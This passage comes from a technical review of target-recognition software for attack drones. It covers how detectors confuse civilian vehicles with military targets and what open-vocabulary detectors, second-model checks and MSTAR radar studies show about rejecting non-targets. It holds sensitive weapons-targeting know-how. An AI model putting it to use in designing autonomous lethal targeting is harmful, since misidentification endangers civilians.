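The setting of the pictures matters too. He and colleagues found that a detector trained on VOC sometimes reported birds in pictures of trees without birds, apparently because it had learned to associate foliage with birds. After retraining with non-targets, it relied more on the objects themselves. If a drone's detector has learned to associate tanks with the tracks and tree lines in its training pictures, adding pictures of tractors in the same places could correct this. Someone also has to check the new pictures for targets. If a military truck stands unlabelled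 behind a tractor, the detector learns to treat the truck as background and becomes more likely to miss real ones.

Wrecks are the riskiest addition because they look so much like targets. A detector that learns to reject tanks with burnt hulls or missing turrets may also reject a working tank whose turret is under a net. Developers would need to measure recall on damaged and camouflaged targets before and after adding wrecks, because an average over all tanks could hide the loss.

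Training on labelled non-targets mainly fixes errors that someone has foreseen. Tests by He and colleagues and by Ilyas and colleagues show that some of the benefit extends to new types of object, but neither test establishes a maximum error rate for any particular type. A developer who discovers a mistake can add the missed type to the training data, but when a one-way attack drone has no radio link, the picture that caused the mistake is usually lost with the drone.

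### Why training cannot guarantee separation

Zhen Fang and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when a detector can learn to recognise unknown objects by training only on known classes. They called the problem learnable if one training procedure can, for every kind of unknown object considered, get arbitrarily close to the best result its type of model allows, given enough examples. They proved that this is generally impossible when known and unknown classes overlap, so that the same picture could show either.

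Suppose a distant army truck and a distant civilian truck produce the same small patch of pixels. On a military supply road, nine in ten such patches might be army trucks, so a detector that accepts them as army trucks is right 90% of the time. On a road to a market, nine in ten might be civilian trucks, so the same decision is wrong 90% of the time. The detector cannot learn which road it will fly over from its training pictures of army trucks, because they are identical in both cases. Adding more of these pictures would not help, and any fixed rule for that patch will usually be wrong on one of the two roads.

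Fang and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible model has no such guarantee even when known and unknown objects never look alike, if the unknown objects can be anything else. They found guarantees under narrower conditions, such as a finite set of possible inputs with no overlap between known and unknown objects. These guarantees concern whole families of problems, so a trained detector can still work well against the particular objects in one region.

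The theorem only partly applies when training includes labelled non-targets, because they give the training procedure information about objects outside the class list. A developer can use pictures of civilian trucks to find the distance at which they become indistinguishable from army trucks, but training on those pictures can't teach the drone to tell the two apart at that distance. It would need a closer view, another sensor or knowledge of the local traffic.

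## Detectors that search for objects named in text

An open-vocabulary detector searches a picture for objects that match names typed in by an operator, such as "tank" and "tractor". The names supplied for one task are called the query list. An operator can add tractors to the search by typing the word, whereas developers would have to retrain an ordinary detector on pictures of tractors.

These detectors are trained on captioned pictures from the internet, which show nearly every common kind of object and so probably include harvesters. Even a detector trained on thousands of pictures of harvesters can report one as a tank if "tank" is on the query list and "harvester" is not.

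### From words to boxes

Many of these detectors build on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures moved each picture's vector closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The similarity between a picture's vector v and the vector t_k of name k is the cosine of the angle between them:

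s_k = (v · t_k) / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖)

CLIP gives a whole picture the name with the highest similarity. An open-vocabulary detector does this for each candidate box.

Suppose the query list is "tank", "truck" and "personnel carrier", and a tank's box has similarities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.25 with the three names. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so the logits are 30, 26 and 25, and the box scores 0.98 for "tank". A harvester with similarities of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.19 also scores 0.98 for "tank", because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An ordinary detector has the same weakness, since it does the same calculation with learned class weights instead of text vectors. If the operator adds "combine harvester" to the list, and the harvester's similarity with that name is 0.29, its score for "tank" falls to 0.01.

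The main models combine words and pictures in different ways. Grounding DINO processes the whole query list together with the picture, so text and image features influence each other in several layers. OWLv2 compares each patch of the picture with each name. YOLO-World, which builds on YOLOv8, can store the text vectors in advance as part of the network's weights. YOLOE is a smaller relative that accepts example pictures as well as names. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) reports speeds of 52 pictures per second for YOLO-World and 65 for YOLOE, against 3 for Grounding DINO. A drone that carries YOLO-World with stored names in effect has an ordinary detector whose class list an engineer can replace before take-off.

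SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, handles each name separately. It computes the probability that the named object is anywhere in the picture and multiplies it by the probability that a particular candidate is that object, assuming the picture contains one (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025).

Suppose the name is "tank" and a field contains only a tractor. If the probability that the picture contains a tank is 0.2 and the other probability is 0.6, the tractor's score is 0.12, which is low enough to ignore. If a real tank stands next to the tractor, the first probability might rise to 0.98. The tractor's score would then be 0.59, even though the tractor has not changed. This design therefore protects a tractor alone in a field better than one parked in a military column.

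### The case for naming objects

When an army fields a new self-propelled gun, the operator of an open-vocabulary detector can add its name or a short description in minutes. The operator can also name non-targets, such as tractors, buses and ambulances. If a detected object matches "tractor" better than "tank", the guidance software can discard it.

Naming an object only works if the network has learned to recognise what the words describe. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) notes that text works poorly for lookalikes that are hard to tell apart in words and for rare objects that appear in few captioned pictures. A self-propelled gun that entered service last month is both rare and similar to a tank. The text network may not have learned its name, and the description "tracked vehicle with a large gun" fits a tank equally well.

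Naming a non-target also doesn't protect it if the detector fails to match the object to its name. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports tests of detectors on street photographs with unusual objects added by an image generator. Every detector missed some of the added objects and some of the real ones. The wording of the query, the scene and the object's position seemed to matter more than what the object was. When the researchers placed objects at random on the road, the misses clustered in particular parts of the image.

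### Removing the right answer from the list

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that open-vocabulary detectors still make the closed-set assumption, except that the closed set is now the query list instead of the training classes.

They tested seven detectors on 4,952 everyday photographs from COCO, which contain 36,781 labelled objects of 80 types. They ran each detector on every photograph twice. In the first run, the query list contained all 80 names, and they recorded which detections were correct. In the second run, they removed the names of everything labelled in that photograph. For a photograph of a dog on a couch, they would remove "dog" and "couch" but leave the other 78 names, including "cat" and "bed". The correct output was then no detections, so they counted every detection as an open-set error.

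The table shows the number of errors and the results at two thresholds. Precision here is the share of accepted detections that were correct detections from the first run rather than errors from the second run.

| Detector | Open-set errors | Precision when 95% of correct detections are kept | Correct detections kept when precision is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVR-CNN | 190,146 | 13.0% | 42.9% |
| ViLD | 1,485,600 | 7.5% | 15.4% |
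| OV-DETR | 1,485,600 | 5.9% | 47.3% |
| RegionCLIP | 493,940 | 9.9% | 39.4% |
| Detic | 495,200 | 8.1% | 42.2% |
| VLDet | 112,923 | 21.9% | 48.5% |
| CORA | 495,200 | 8.1% | 24.7% |

The error counts look worse than they are because Miller and colleagues set no minimum score, so even the weakest detections counted. ViLD and OV-DETR made exactly 300 errors per photograph, and Detic and CORA exactly 100, which suggests that these four output as many boxes as their settings allowed. Miller and colleagues say that a high count is not a problem if all the errors have low scores.

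The precision figures are more informative because they apply a threshold. A threshold that kept 95% of VLDet's correct detections also let through about 50,000 errors, or 10 per photograph. The equivalent threshold for OV-DETR let through about 240,000, or 48 per photograph. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision discarded more than half of every detector's correct detections. Even before that loss, the detectors had correctly found only a minority of the objects (14,751 of 36,781 for VLDet).

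AUROC barely reflects the problem. OV-DETR had an AUROC of 0.97 in this test, although only 5.9% of the detections it accepted at the looser threshold were correct. It made 94 errors for every correct detection, so even the small share of errors that passed the threshold far outnumbered the correct detections.

The numbers do not apply directly to a drone. With more than 70 names on the list, each part of a photograph had many chances to match something, while a drone might search for only three names. But most of the objects COCO names are easy to tell apart, and a drone's list would be full of similar vehicles. None of the seven detectors reliably reported nothing when the right name was missing from the list, even though the objects were among the most common on the internet.

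The more accurate detectors were not clearly better at rejecting objects missing from the query list. ViLD was the most accurate of the seven detectors on listed objects but had the worst overall result on missing ones. Among the six classifiers that Miller and colleagues tested on ImageNet, however, the more accurate ones were also better at rejecting missing objects, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers.

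### Random words and longer lists

One remedy is to give the detector options besides the names of real objects. Most of the seven detectors already had one such option, either the word "background" or a vector of zeros. Miller and colleagues added more by passing random invented words, such as "braxl", through the text network, and by drawing random vectors with the same average and spread as the vectors of the real names. A box that matched one of these better than any real name no longer counted as a detection.

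The table shows some of the results, with counts rounded to the nearest thousand where they are large.

| Detector | Added to the list | Open-set errors | Correct detections | Precision when 95% of correct detections are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | Nothing | 1,486,000 | 15,818 | 5.9% |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 239,000 | 13,433 | 27.0% |
| OV-DETR | 100 random vectors | 356,000 | 14,699 | 18.2% |
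| ViLD | Nothing | 1,486,000 | 16,011 | 7.5% |
| ViLD | 100 random words | 1,089,000 | 15,772 | 2.7% |
| VLDet | Nothing | 113,000 | 14,751 | 21.9% |
| VLDet | 5 random vectors | 1,382 | 8,464 | 91.3% |
| Detic | Nothing | 495,000 | 14,670 | 8.1% |
| Detic | 5 random vectors | 6,346 | 10,070 | 74.5% |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 0 | 371 | 100% |

OV-DETR benefited most clearly, but nearly three in four of its accepted detections were still errors. Random words removed about a quarter of ViLD's errors but made its precision worse. VLDet's 91.3% came with a loss of 43% of its correct detections. Detic made no errors with 100 random vectors because it detected almost nothing. Random vectors lie in the same region as the vectors of real names, so they can capture real targets as easily as unfamiliar objects.

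The classifiers showed a similar trade-off. With 2,500 random words, the errors of a network called ImageBind fell by more than half, but its accuracy on listed objects dropped from 76.8% to 68.4%. In CLIP, random words mostly removed errors that already had low scores, which an ordinary threshold could have caught. Some words worked far better than others (one of the best for ImageBind was "awy"), and Miller and colleagues had no way to predict which would help.

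They also tried adding real nouns, but only with classifiers. They chose names related to the ImageNet classes, but not so closely that any would be a correct answer for a test picture. As the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate on listed objects and worse at rejecting unlisted ones. Listing every noun in the dictionary would not solve the problem, because each added name is one more that could be wrongly assigned to a real target or matched to an unfamiliar object.

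The extra names in this experiment were never correct answers, so it measured the harm from a longer list but not the benefit of naming a non-target that the drone will encounter. For a drone, a short list of local non-targets is probably better than a long general one. *QueryAdapter* (2025) describes a way to build such a list for a robot. Software writes captions for objects the robot has already seen, and the most common names in those captions become the negative names. A drone's developers could do the same with video from earlier flights over the region.

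A list like this can help even when it is incomplete. If it contains "tractor" and "harvester" but not "excavator", the detector might mislabel an excavator as a tractor, but the drone would not attack it. The danger is greatest when every similar object on the list is a target.

### Whether newer models do better

All seven detectors that Miller and colleagues tested are older designs, and no one seems to have published a rerun of their experiment on Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, YOLOE or SAM 3. Two later studies measure something close to it, namely whether a model can tell that a named object is absent from a picture. Both use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

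MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An MCC of 1 means every answer is right, and 0 means the answers are no better than chance. If half the named objects are present and the model answers correctly for 80% of the present ones and 80% of the absent ones, the MCC is 0.6.

Carion and colleagues give the best evidence that training can reduce these errors. They trained SAM 3 to find nothing when given the names of objects that were absent from a training picture but similar to those in it, much as an ordinary detector is trained on labelled non-targets. In short training runs, the MCC was 0.44 with no such names, 0.62 with five per picture and 0.68 with thirty. The finished model reached 0.82 on a test with hundreds of thousands of possible names, compared with 0.94 for people.

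SAM 3 did much worse on overhead pictures. *OVEarth-Bench* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 model versions on 520 satellite and aerial pictures. It used names of objects in the pictures, along with 1,029 different phrases for similar objects that three experts confirmed were absent. SAM 3 had an MCC of 0.35. If half the objects had been present, this would mean a wrong answer about one time in three. YOLO-World scored 0.01 and Grounding DINO −0.03. Only Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general-purpose model that takes both pictures and text, scored higher than SAM 3, at 0.60.

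A low MCC can come from missing real objects as well as from reporting absent ones. YOLO-World found fewer than 2% of the objects in these pictures, so its low MCC probably comes mostly from misses. Across the 48 models with a defined MCC, how well a model outlined objects was almost unrelated to how well it rejected absent ones, with a rank correlation of 0.11.

### Asking a second model about the reported class

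An engineer can keep the drone's existing detector and use an open-vocabulary model to check its reports. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, September 2026) describes such a method. An ordinary detector first reports boxes and classes. The software then gives the open-vocabulary model, SAM 3, only the class names that the detector reported. If SAM 3 finds an object of the same class in roughly the same place, the software accepts the report. Otherwise, it marks the object as unfamiliar. In the paper's opening example, a detector reports an elephant as a cow. SAM 3 finds no cow there, so the software rejects the report.

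"Roughly the same place" means an overlap of at least 20%. SAM 3's box must also score above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more unfamiliar objects, but also more real targets. The method requires no retraining and works with any detector.

The next table compares it with RONIN, the best earlier method that needed no training for the task. RONIN uses an image generator to repaint each object as the class the detector assigned, then measures how much the picture changed. Both methods checked detections from Deformable DETR.

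| Listed classes | Unfamiliar pictures | RONIN: FPR95 | SAM3-O2D2: FPR95 | SAM3-O2D2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | 25% | 7% | 0.98 |
| VOC | OpenImages | 19% | 17% | 0.95 |
| Driving scenes | COCO | 26% | 5% | 0.98 |
| Driving scenes | OpenImages | 23% | 5% | 0.98 |

These are among the best results for any check that works on a finished detector. Some of the remaining errors may not be errors, because Görnhardt and colleagues used the older benchmark, in which some "unfamiliar" pictures contain listed objects. In one picture, the detector and SAM 3 both correctly found a bottle, which the benchmark counted as a mistake.

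The standard test is also too easy in one respect, because it doesn't deliberately include pictures that mix known and unfamiliar objects. When Görnhardt and colleagues ran a test on COCO photographs that contain both, the share of unfamiliar objects that passed rose from 7% to 16%. It rose to 21% when they dropped the requirement that the boxes overlap, because any real cow in the picture could then confirm a false report of another one.

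The check is weakest for small objects, and objects look small to a drone that decides from far away. In the VOC test with COCO pictures, 22% of small unfamiliar objects passed the check, compared with 4% of large ones. The figure was 11% in dark parts of the pictures and 6% in bright parts.

If a detector reported 45% of tractors as tanks and SAM 3 accepted 16% of those reports, about 7% of all tractors would still be identified as tanks. That is a large improvement, but the 16% is an average over all unfamiliar objects in the test, and the rate is probably higher for close lookalikes.

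### When both models are wrong

A second model helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. Görnhardt and colleagues show a case in which the detector reported a pineapple as a potted plant, and SAM 3, searching for a potted plant, found one in the same place. Both models probably made this mistake for the same reason, since a pineapple's tuft of leaves above a rounded body looks like a plant in a pot.

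Broad names make such agreement more likely. If the reported class is "armoured vehicle", SAM 3 may accept an armoured bank van because the name fits it. Both models would also accept a tank displayed on a plinth at a war memorial, and both would be right about what it is. The check compares a picture with a name, which may not describe what makes something a target.

Agreement between the two models is also weak evidence when a tractor is too far away to distinguish from a tank, because the larger network receives the same pixels as the smaller one. Netting, smoke and glare could mislead both models because both use the same frame. A second look from another angle, or through a thermal camera, would provide more independent evidence than running a second network on the same image.

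SAM 3 can also fail to find a real target, though this was rare in the VOC test with COCO pictures. At a threshold that rejected 5% of the detector's reports on ordinary pictures, only 0.27% of all reports were rejected because SAM 3 had failed to find a real object. The other 4.73% were the detector's own mistakes, such as wrong classes or boxes around nothing, which a drone should reject anyway. But the listed classes in these tests were everyday ones like cars, chairs and cows. SAM 3 may be far worse at finding particular military vehicles by name, and a developer would have to measure how many real ones it missed.

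### Pictures from the air

Most open-vocabulary detectors were trained on photographs taken at ground level. A truck seen from directly above shows a rectangular roof and no wheels. Any caption on a satellite image that includes the truck probably doesn't mention it.

Tsourveloudis tested five of these detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite pictures with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. None had extra training on such pictures.

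| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| LLMDet | 7.3% | 44.1% |
| YOLOE | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| YOLO-World | 1.5% | 42.1% |
| Grounding DINO, all 80 names | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Grounding DINO, only names of objects present | 3.9% | 60.4% |

OWLv2 found the most objects, but more than two-thirds of its detections were wrong. The two fastest models, which would suit a drone best, missed about 98% of the objects.

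The last two rows show how much the query list matters. When Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO only the names of objects that were in each picture, one at a time, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.5% to 7.4%. Even then, the detector missed 96% of the objects, so he goes too far in concluding that the main problem is confusion between names rather than poor vision. A drone can't use this method because it doesn't know in advance what is below it.

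Putting "Aerial view of" before each object's name in the text prompt raised precision from 60% to 93% but lowered recall from 3.9% to 2.3%. Adding synonyms also lowered recall slightly.

A small drone would probably get better results than these. Many of the pictures came from satellites and showed objects only a few pixels wide, while a drone at low altitude often sees vehicles from the side and at closer range. Across the collections in the test, F1 ranged from 0.53 on one with fairly large, well-separated objects to 0.12 on one with dense scenes and closely related types. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector that does well on one set of aerial pictures will do well on another.

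Newer models still perform poorly on overhead pictures. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on such pictures, and the best at drawing boxes had an F1 of 24.5%. Grounding DINO had 9.2%, and LAE-DINO, a version trained on aerial pictures, had 9.1%.

Training on aerial pictures can greatly improve an open-vocabulary detector's accuracy from the air. *OS-W2S* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO's average precision on a large aerial collection was 7.7% without extra training, 17.8% after adaptation to aerial pictures and 57.3% after full fine-tuning on that collection. A developer who wants such a detector to work from the air will therefore probably have to collect and label aerial pictures. The detector may still accept new names afterwards, but it will have lost its main attraction, which was that it needed no new pictures.

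### Telling similar vehicles apart

A drone's query list would contain names with similar meanings, such as "tank", "self-propelled gun" and "infantry fighting vehicle". Open-vocabulary detectors are weak at such distinctions even in everyday scenes. In the aerial test, the low F1 of 0.12 came from FAIR1M, a dataset that divides its objects into 37 detailed types. The full list of 80 names also included "vehicle", "passenger car", "small car" and "pickup truck". More than one of these can be correct for the same object, but the test counts only one as right.

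*Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) reports that existing detectors often missed more objects when the text was more complex and named more objects, and that they were especially likely to miss parts of objects. An operator who replaces "truck" with "truck with rocket tubes on the back" might therefore spare more civilian trucks but also miss some rocket launchers.

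Example pictures can show differences that are hard to put into words. SAM 3 accepts boxes around examples of what to find and what to ignore, and Carion and colleagues report large improvements after a user makes three such corrections. *T-Rex-Omni* uses example pictures of non-targets because detectors given only examples of the target still mistake close lookalikes for it. A drone could store example pictures of tractors and harvesters as non-targets. The developers would again need pictures of each non-target, though perhaps only a few.

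### General multimodal models as checkers

General multimodal models, such as Gemini, Claude and the GPT series, can answer plain-language questions about pictures. One of them could be given an enlarged picture of each reported target and asked, "Is this a tank?" These models cover far more kinds of object than a drone's detector does, and they can take account of context, such as a plinth under a tank or a red cross on a van.

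The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a small detector could draw the boxes and leave only the decision about the class to a larger model. Qwen3-VL-4B was the best of their models at deciding whether a named object was present, but it could hardly locate anything, with a recall of 0.15%. Even with this division, an MCC of 0.60 corresponds to reporting about one in five absent objects as present, if the model is equally accurate on present and absent objects.

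The strongest models do far better than this, but they are not consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text.

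The questions are not about vehicles, so they don't measure a drone's error rate. The inconsistency still matters because a drone's camera captures many slightly different frames of the same object, and a model that correctly rejects a tractor in one frame may accept it in the next.

Other recent tests have given mixed results on how well these models see. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best model found the right answer within three tries for only 66% of them. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about which objects in real scenes are closer or further left, compared with 87% for people, and its lead was larger on questions about distance. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. Neither test involved identifying vehicles, and a model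 that judges distance well may still be poor at noticing the detail that distinguishes an excavator from a tank.

A trained checker can improve on a good detector. Carion and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a multimodal model, on people's decisions to accept or reject SAM 3's output. Using the checker's estimate of whether an object was present, instead of SAM 3's own, raised the MCC from 0.82 to 0.86. Adding a second checker to remove badly drawn outlines raised it to 0.87. People scored 0.94, so the two checkers closed less than half the gap between SAM 3 and people.

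The wording of the question can bring back the query-list problem. "Is this a tank?" offers only one name, and *DASH* (2025) collects pictures that lead multimodal models to say an object is present when it is not. "Is this a tank, a tractor or a harvester?" is a query list of three names, none of them correct for an excavator. "What is this?" avoids the list, but the software must then decide whether an answer such as "tracked vehicle" or "heavy machinery" is enough to justify an attack.

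## What has been measured on military target imagery

Most of the error rates given so far come from photographs of animals, furniture and traffic. Military researchers have measured the same errors on images of tanks and trucks since the 1990s, mainly with radar but also with visible and thermal cameras. The results vary widely with image sharpness and the choice of confuser. In one radar test with very sharp images, a recogniser rejected 94% of the confuser images. With much coarser images, a recogniser of the same design labelled 91% of one confuser's images as targets.

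### Forced choices and the reject option

Most of the radar images come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In autumn 1995, researchers used synthetic-aperture radar to record military vehicles from every side at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. This radar combines the echoes it receives along a flight path into an image, in which a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points. Nearly all the vehicles in the collection are military, but it also includes a bulldozer.

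In the simplest recognition test, the software must choose a target for every image. That is reasonable if every image shows one of the targets, but it means the software will misidentify every confuser (an object that is not one of the targets). Researchers therefore added a reject option, which lets the software label an image "unknown" when even the best match is poor.

In *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models*, Bhanu and Jones's system named fewer targets correctly when it could answer "unknown". The system picks out a few dozen of the brightest points in an image and compares the spacing and brightness of each pair with stored tables for four vehicles. Every pair that fits a vehicle adds votes for it. When the system had to choose one of the four, its better versions named 92% to 94% of the target images correctly. One version that needed at least 1,100 votes to name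 a vehicle got 78% right, called 20% unknown and gave 3% the wrong name.

The system lost about one in six correct identifications in exchange for being able to reject a confuser, the BRDM2, which is a light wheeled armoured vehicle. It called 178 of the 246 BRDM2 images unknown but labelled the other 68 (28%) as targets, 62 as one of two troop carriers and 6 as a tank.

### Coarser images

*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) has the clearest measurements of how image sharpness affects rejection. The team worked at Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, on software that finds vehicles in radar images and passes them to human analysts. For each of ten vehicle types, the software stores 72 templates, one for every 5 degrees of rotation. It compares a new image with every template and reports the type whose template has the smallest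 average squared difference from the image, or "unknown" if no template fits well.

They tested it on six other tanks and armoured vehicles of the types it was trained on, and on two confusers, a Humvee and an M35 truck. The table gives rates calculated from their counts at three resolutions, where resolution is the size of the smallest detail the radar can separate.

| Resolution | Targets named correctly | Targets called unknown | Humvee images reported as targets | M35 images reported as targets |
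|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 96% | 4% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.5 m | 92% | 3% | 75% | 5% |
| 1.0 m | 47% | 5% | 91% | 31% |

Going from 0.3 to 0.5 metres hardly affected how well the software recognised its targets, but it more than tripled the errors on the Humvee. At 0.5 metres, the software labelled nearly half of the Humvee images as an M113, a tracked troop carrier. A developer who tested the software only on its targets would have missed the increase in errors.

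Novak and colleagues concluded that a resolution of 0.5 metres or better was enough for reliable recognition, based on an average of 84% correct across all eight test vehicles at 0.5 metres. Their conclusion was about software whose reports human analysts would review, and it doesn't carry over to a weapon that attacks whatever it recognises.

The software also did not become more cautious as the images got worse. At 1.0 metre resolution it misidentified 47% of the real targets but called only 5% of them unknown. Blurring makes an image match every template less exactly, but it also removes the details that would rule a template out.

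Sharpening the radar images reduced errors on the confusers. For the Humvee, the errors fell from 23% to 9% at 0.3-metre resolution and from 91% to 62% at 1.0-metre resolution. Comparing the sharpened 1.0-metre images with the templates took 81 times as much computing as before. Novak and colleagues then narrowed the search using the unsharpened image, which was about 30 times faster but lowered the share of correct answers from 73% to 70%.

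The test also included the opposite error, in which the software labels a listed target unknown. One T72 tank had fuel drums on its rear that the training tank lacked, and the software labeled 39 of its 255 images unknown. Another T72 had no side skirts, and the software labeled only 4 of its 251 images unknown. An added part can therefore make a listed target look unfamiliar, and netting or paint might do the same for a drone's camera.

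Ordinary background was much easier to reject than vehicles. Novak and colleagues ran the complete system over 30 square kilometres of natural and man-made clutter at 1.0-metre resolution. Its first stage picked out 905 bright objects that were not targets. The later stages removed all but three of them, at a setting that still found 80% of the targets. The rate of three false alarms in 30 square kilometres is accurate for that landscape, but it can't be used to estimate the rate in a landscape with Humvees in it.

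### Equal accuracy, unequal rejection

The type of classifier can matter as much as the image. *Learning from Examples with Information Theoretic Criteria* reports a test of four classifiers on three MSTAR vehicles, the T72, BTR70 and BMP2. The test also used 275 images of two other vehicles as confusers. The table shows each classifier's error rate when forced to choose among the three targets, then the share of confusers it accepted when its threshold was set to detect 90% of the targets.

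| Classifier | Wrong target in a forced choice | Confusers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple perceptron | 9.0% | 78% |
| Optimal hyperplane | 5.3% | 52% |
| Perceptron trained to preserve information about the class | 5.1% | 36% |
| Support vector machine | 5.4% | 32% |

The optimal hyperplane and the support vector machine distinguished the three targets equally well, but the optimal hyperplane accepted far more confusers. Its boundaries are flat surfaces through the space of possible images, so the region it assigns to a target extends indefinitely on one side. Scheirer and colleagues later formally defined this open-space problem. The support vector machine in this test used a measure of similarity that fades with distance from the training examples, which keeps each target's region small, but it still accepted about a third of the confusers.

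The result also limits what a developer can conclude from Vaze and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks are usually better at rejecting unfamiliar objects. They compared neural networks of broadly similar kinds. Different kinds of classifier can be equally accurate on the targets but differ greatly in how well they reject unfamiliar objects.

### Training on some confusers and testing on others

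*Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (Ramamoorthy and Casasent, 2004) tested rejection with eight target types and four confusers, two of which earlier studies had already used. Researchers who reuse the same few confusers can end up designing methods that suit those vehicles. A confuser may also have been in the recogniser's training data, which makes it easier to reject.

*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) addresses the second problem by dividing vehicles into three groups. Mission targets are the vehicles the system should name. In-library confusers appear in training as examples to reject. Out-of-library confusers appear only in the test, so they show whether the system can reject vehicles it was not trained on. The study uses ten mission targets and three in-library confusers, and the remaining vehicle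 types are out-of-library confusers.

Their networks learn to give targets strong features and confusers weak ones. If ‖f‖ is the length of an image's feature list, the loss is

for a target: J = J_E + λ max(ξ − ‖f‖, 0)²

for a confuser: J = J_E + λ ‖f‖²

J_E is the outlier exposure loss, which rewards the correct class for a target and equal scores for a confuser. The constant ξ, which Flynn and colleagues set to 50, is the length that a target's features should reach, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A tank with a feature length of 42 adds a penalty of 64 before weighting, and one with a length of 55 adds none. A confuser with a length of 12 adds 144. After training, the system rejects any image whose feature length is below a threshold.

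An excavator that shares many features with a tank may still pass this threshold. Training on in-library confusers helps only if the network learns from them which shared features to ignore.

Flynn and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets rejected. Suppose one threshold rejects 90% of confusers and 10% of targets, and a stricter one rejects 97% and 20%. The differences are 80 and 77 percentage points, so the rule selects the first, although it accepts more than three times as many confusers. The rule gives equal weight to the rates of missed targets and accepted confusers, but a drone's developers may want to weight them differently.

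Most of the training images in this work are simulated. Software calculates how radar waves would bounce off a three-dimensional model of each vehicle, and the researchers add at most 250 real images. Simulation lets developers create images of confusers that nobody has recorded, but simulated images do not match real ones exactly. To compensate, Flynn and colleagues train 25 networks from different random starting points and combine their outputs. They note that a few networks with strong wrong answers can distort a simple average.

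### Visible and thermal pictures

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), a study by Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, reports a test closer to a drone's sensors. The researchers describe it as the first work on open-set recognition for military targets, though radar researchers had been testing confuser rejection for 25 years.

The experiments used the DSIAC collection, which has visible and thermal pictures of eight vehicle types. Six are military (the BTR70, BRDM2, BMP2, T72, ZSU23 and 2S3), and the other two are a pickup and a sport vehicle. In each trial, five types chosen at random were treated as known and the other three were held out as unknown. This was repeated for three random divisions, with pictures taken from 1, 2 and 3 kilometres away.

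Their method adds what they call a category-aware binary classifier to an ordinary network. The network first turns a picture into features. An ordinary softmax classifier uses these to choose the most likely of the five known types. Five small classifiers also use the features, each giving a probability p_i that the picture shows its own type. The loss for these small classifiers, for a picture of type y, is

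L = −log p_y − min_{i ≠ y} log(1 − p_i)

The first term trains the correct classifier to accept the picture. The second trains only one wrong classifier, the one closest to accepting the picture, to reject it. Suppose that for a picture of a T72, the T72 classifier gives 0.8, the BMP2 classifier 0.4 and the pickup classifier 0.05. The loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.73, and the pickup classifier contributes nothing. Without this restriction, each classifier would be trained on four times as many pictures to reject as to accept, and would learn to reject too much.

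For a new picture, the system checks only the small classifier for the type that softmax chooses. If softmax chooses "T72" and the T72 classifier outputs less than 0.9, the system answers "unknown".

The next table gives the AUROC for separating known from unknown vehicles. OpenMax moves part of each logit to an "unknown" class.

| Method | Visible, 1 km | Visible, 3 km | Thermal, 1 km | Thermal, 3 km |
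|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Largest logit | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| OpenMax | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Binary classifiers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The binary classifiers were clearly better on visible-light pictures from 1 kilometre. At 3 kilometres they led OpenMax by about half a point, while each method's results varied by 5 to 10 points between runs. When pictures from all distances were combined, they beat plain softmax by 0.2 points on visible-light pictures and 0.9 points on thermal ones.

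Distance affected the results more than the choice of method did. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 95% of known vehicles would also accept about 7% of unknown vehicles in visible-light images taken from 1 kilometre. At 3 kilometres, it would accept more than a third of unknown vehicles in visible-light images and about half in thermal images.

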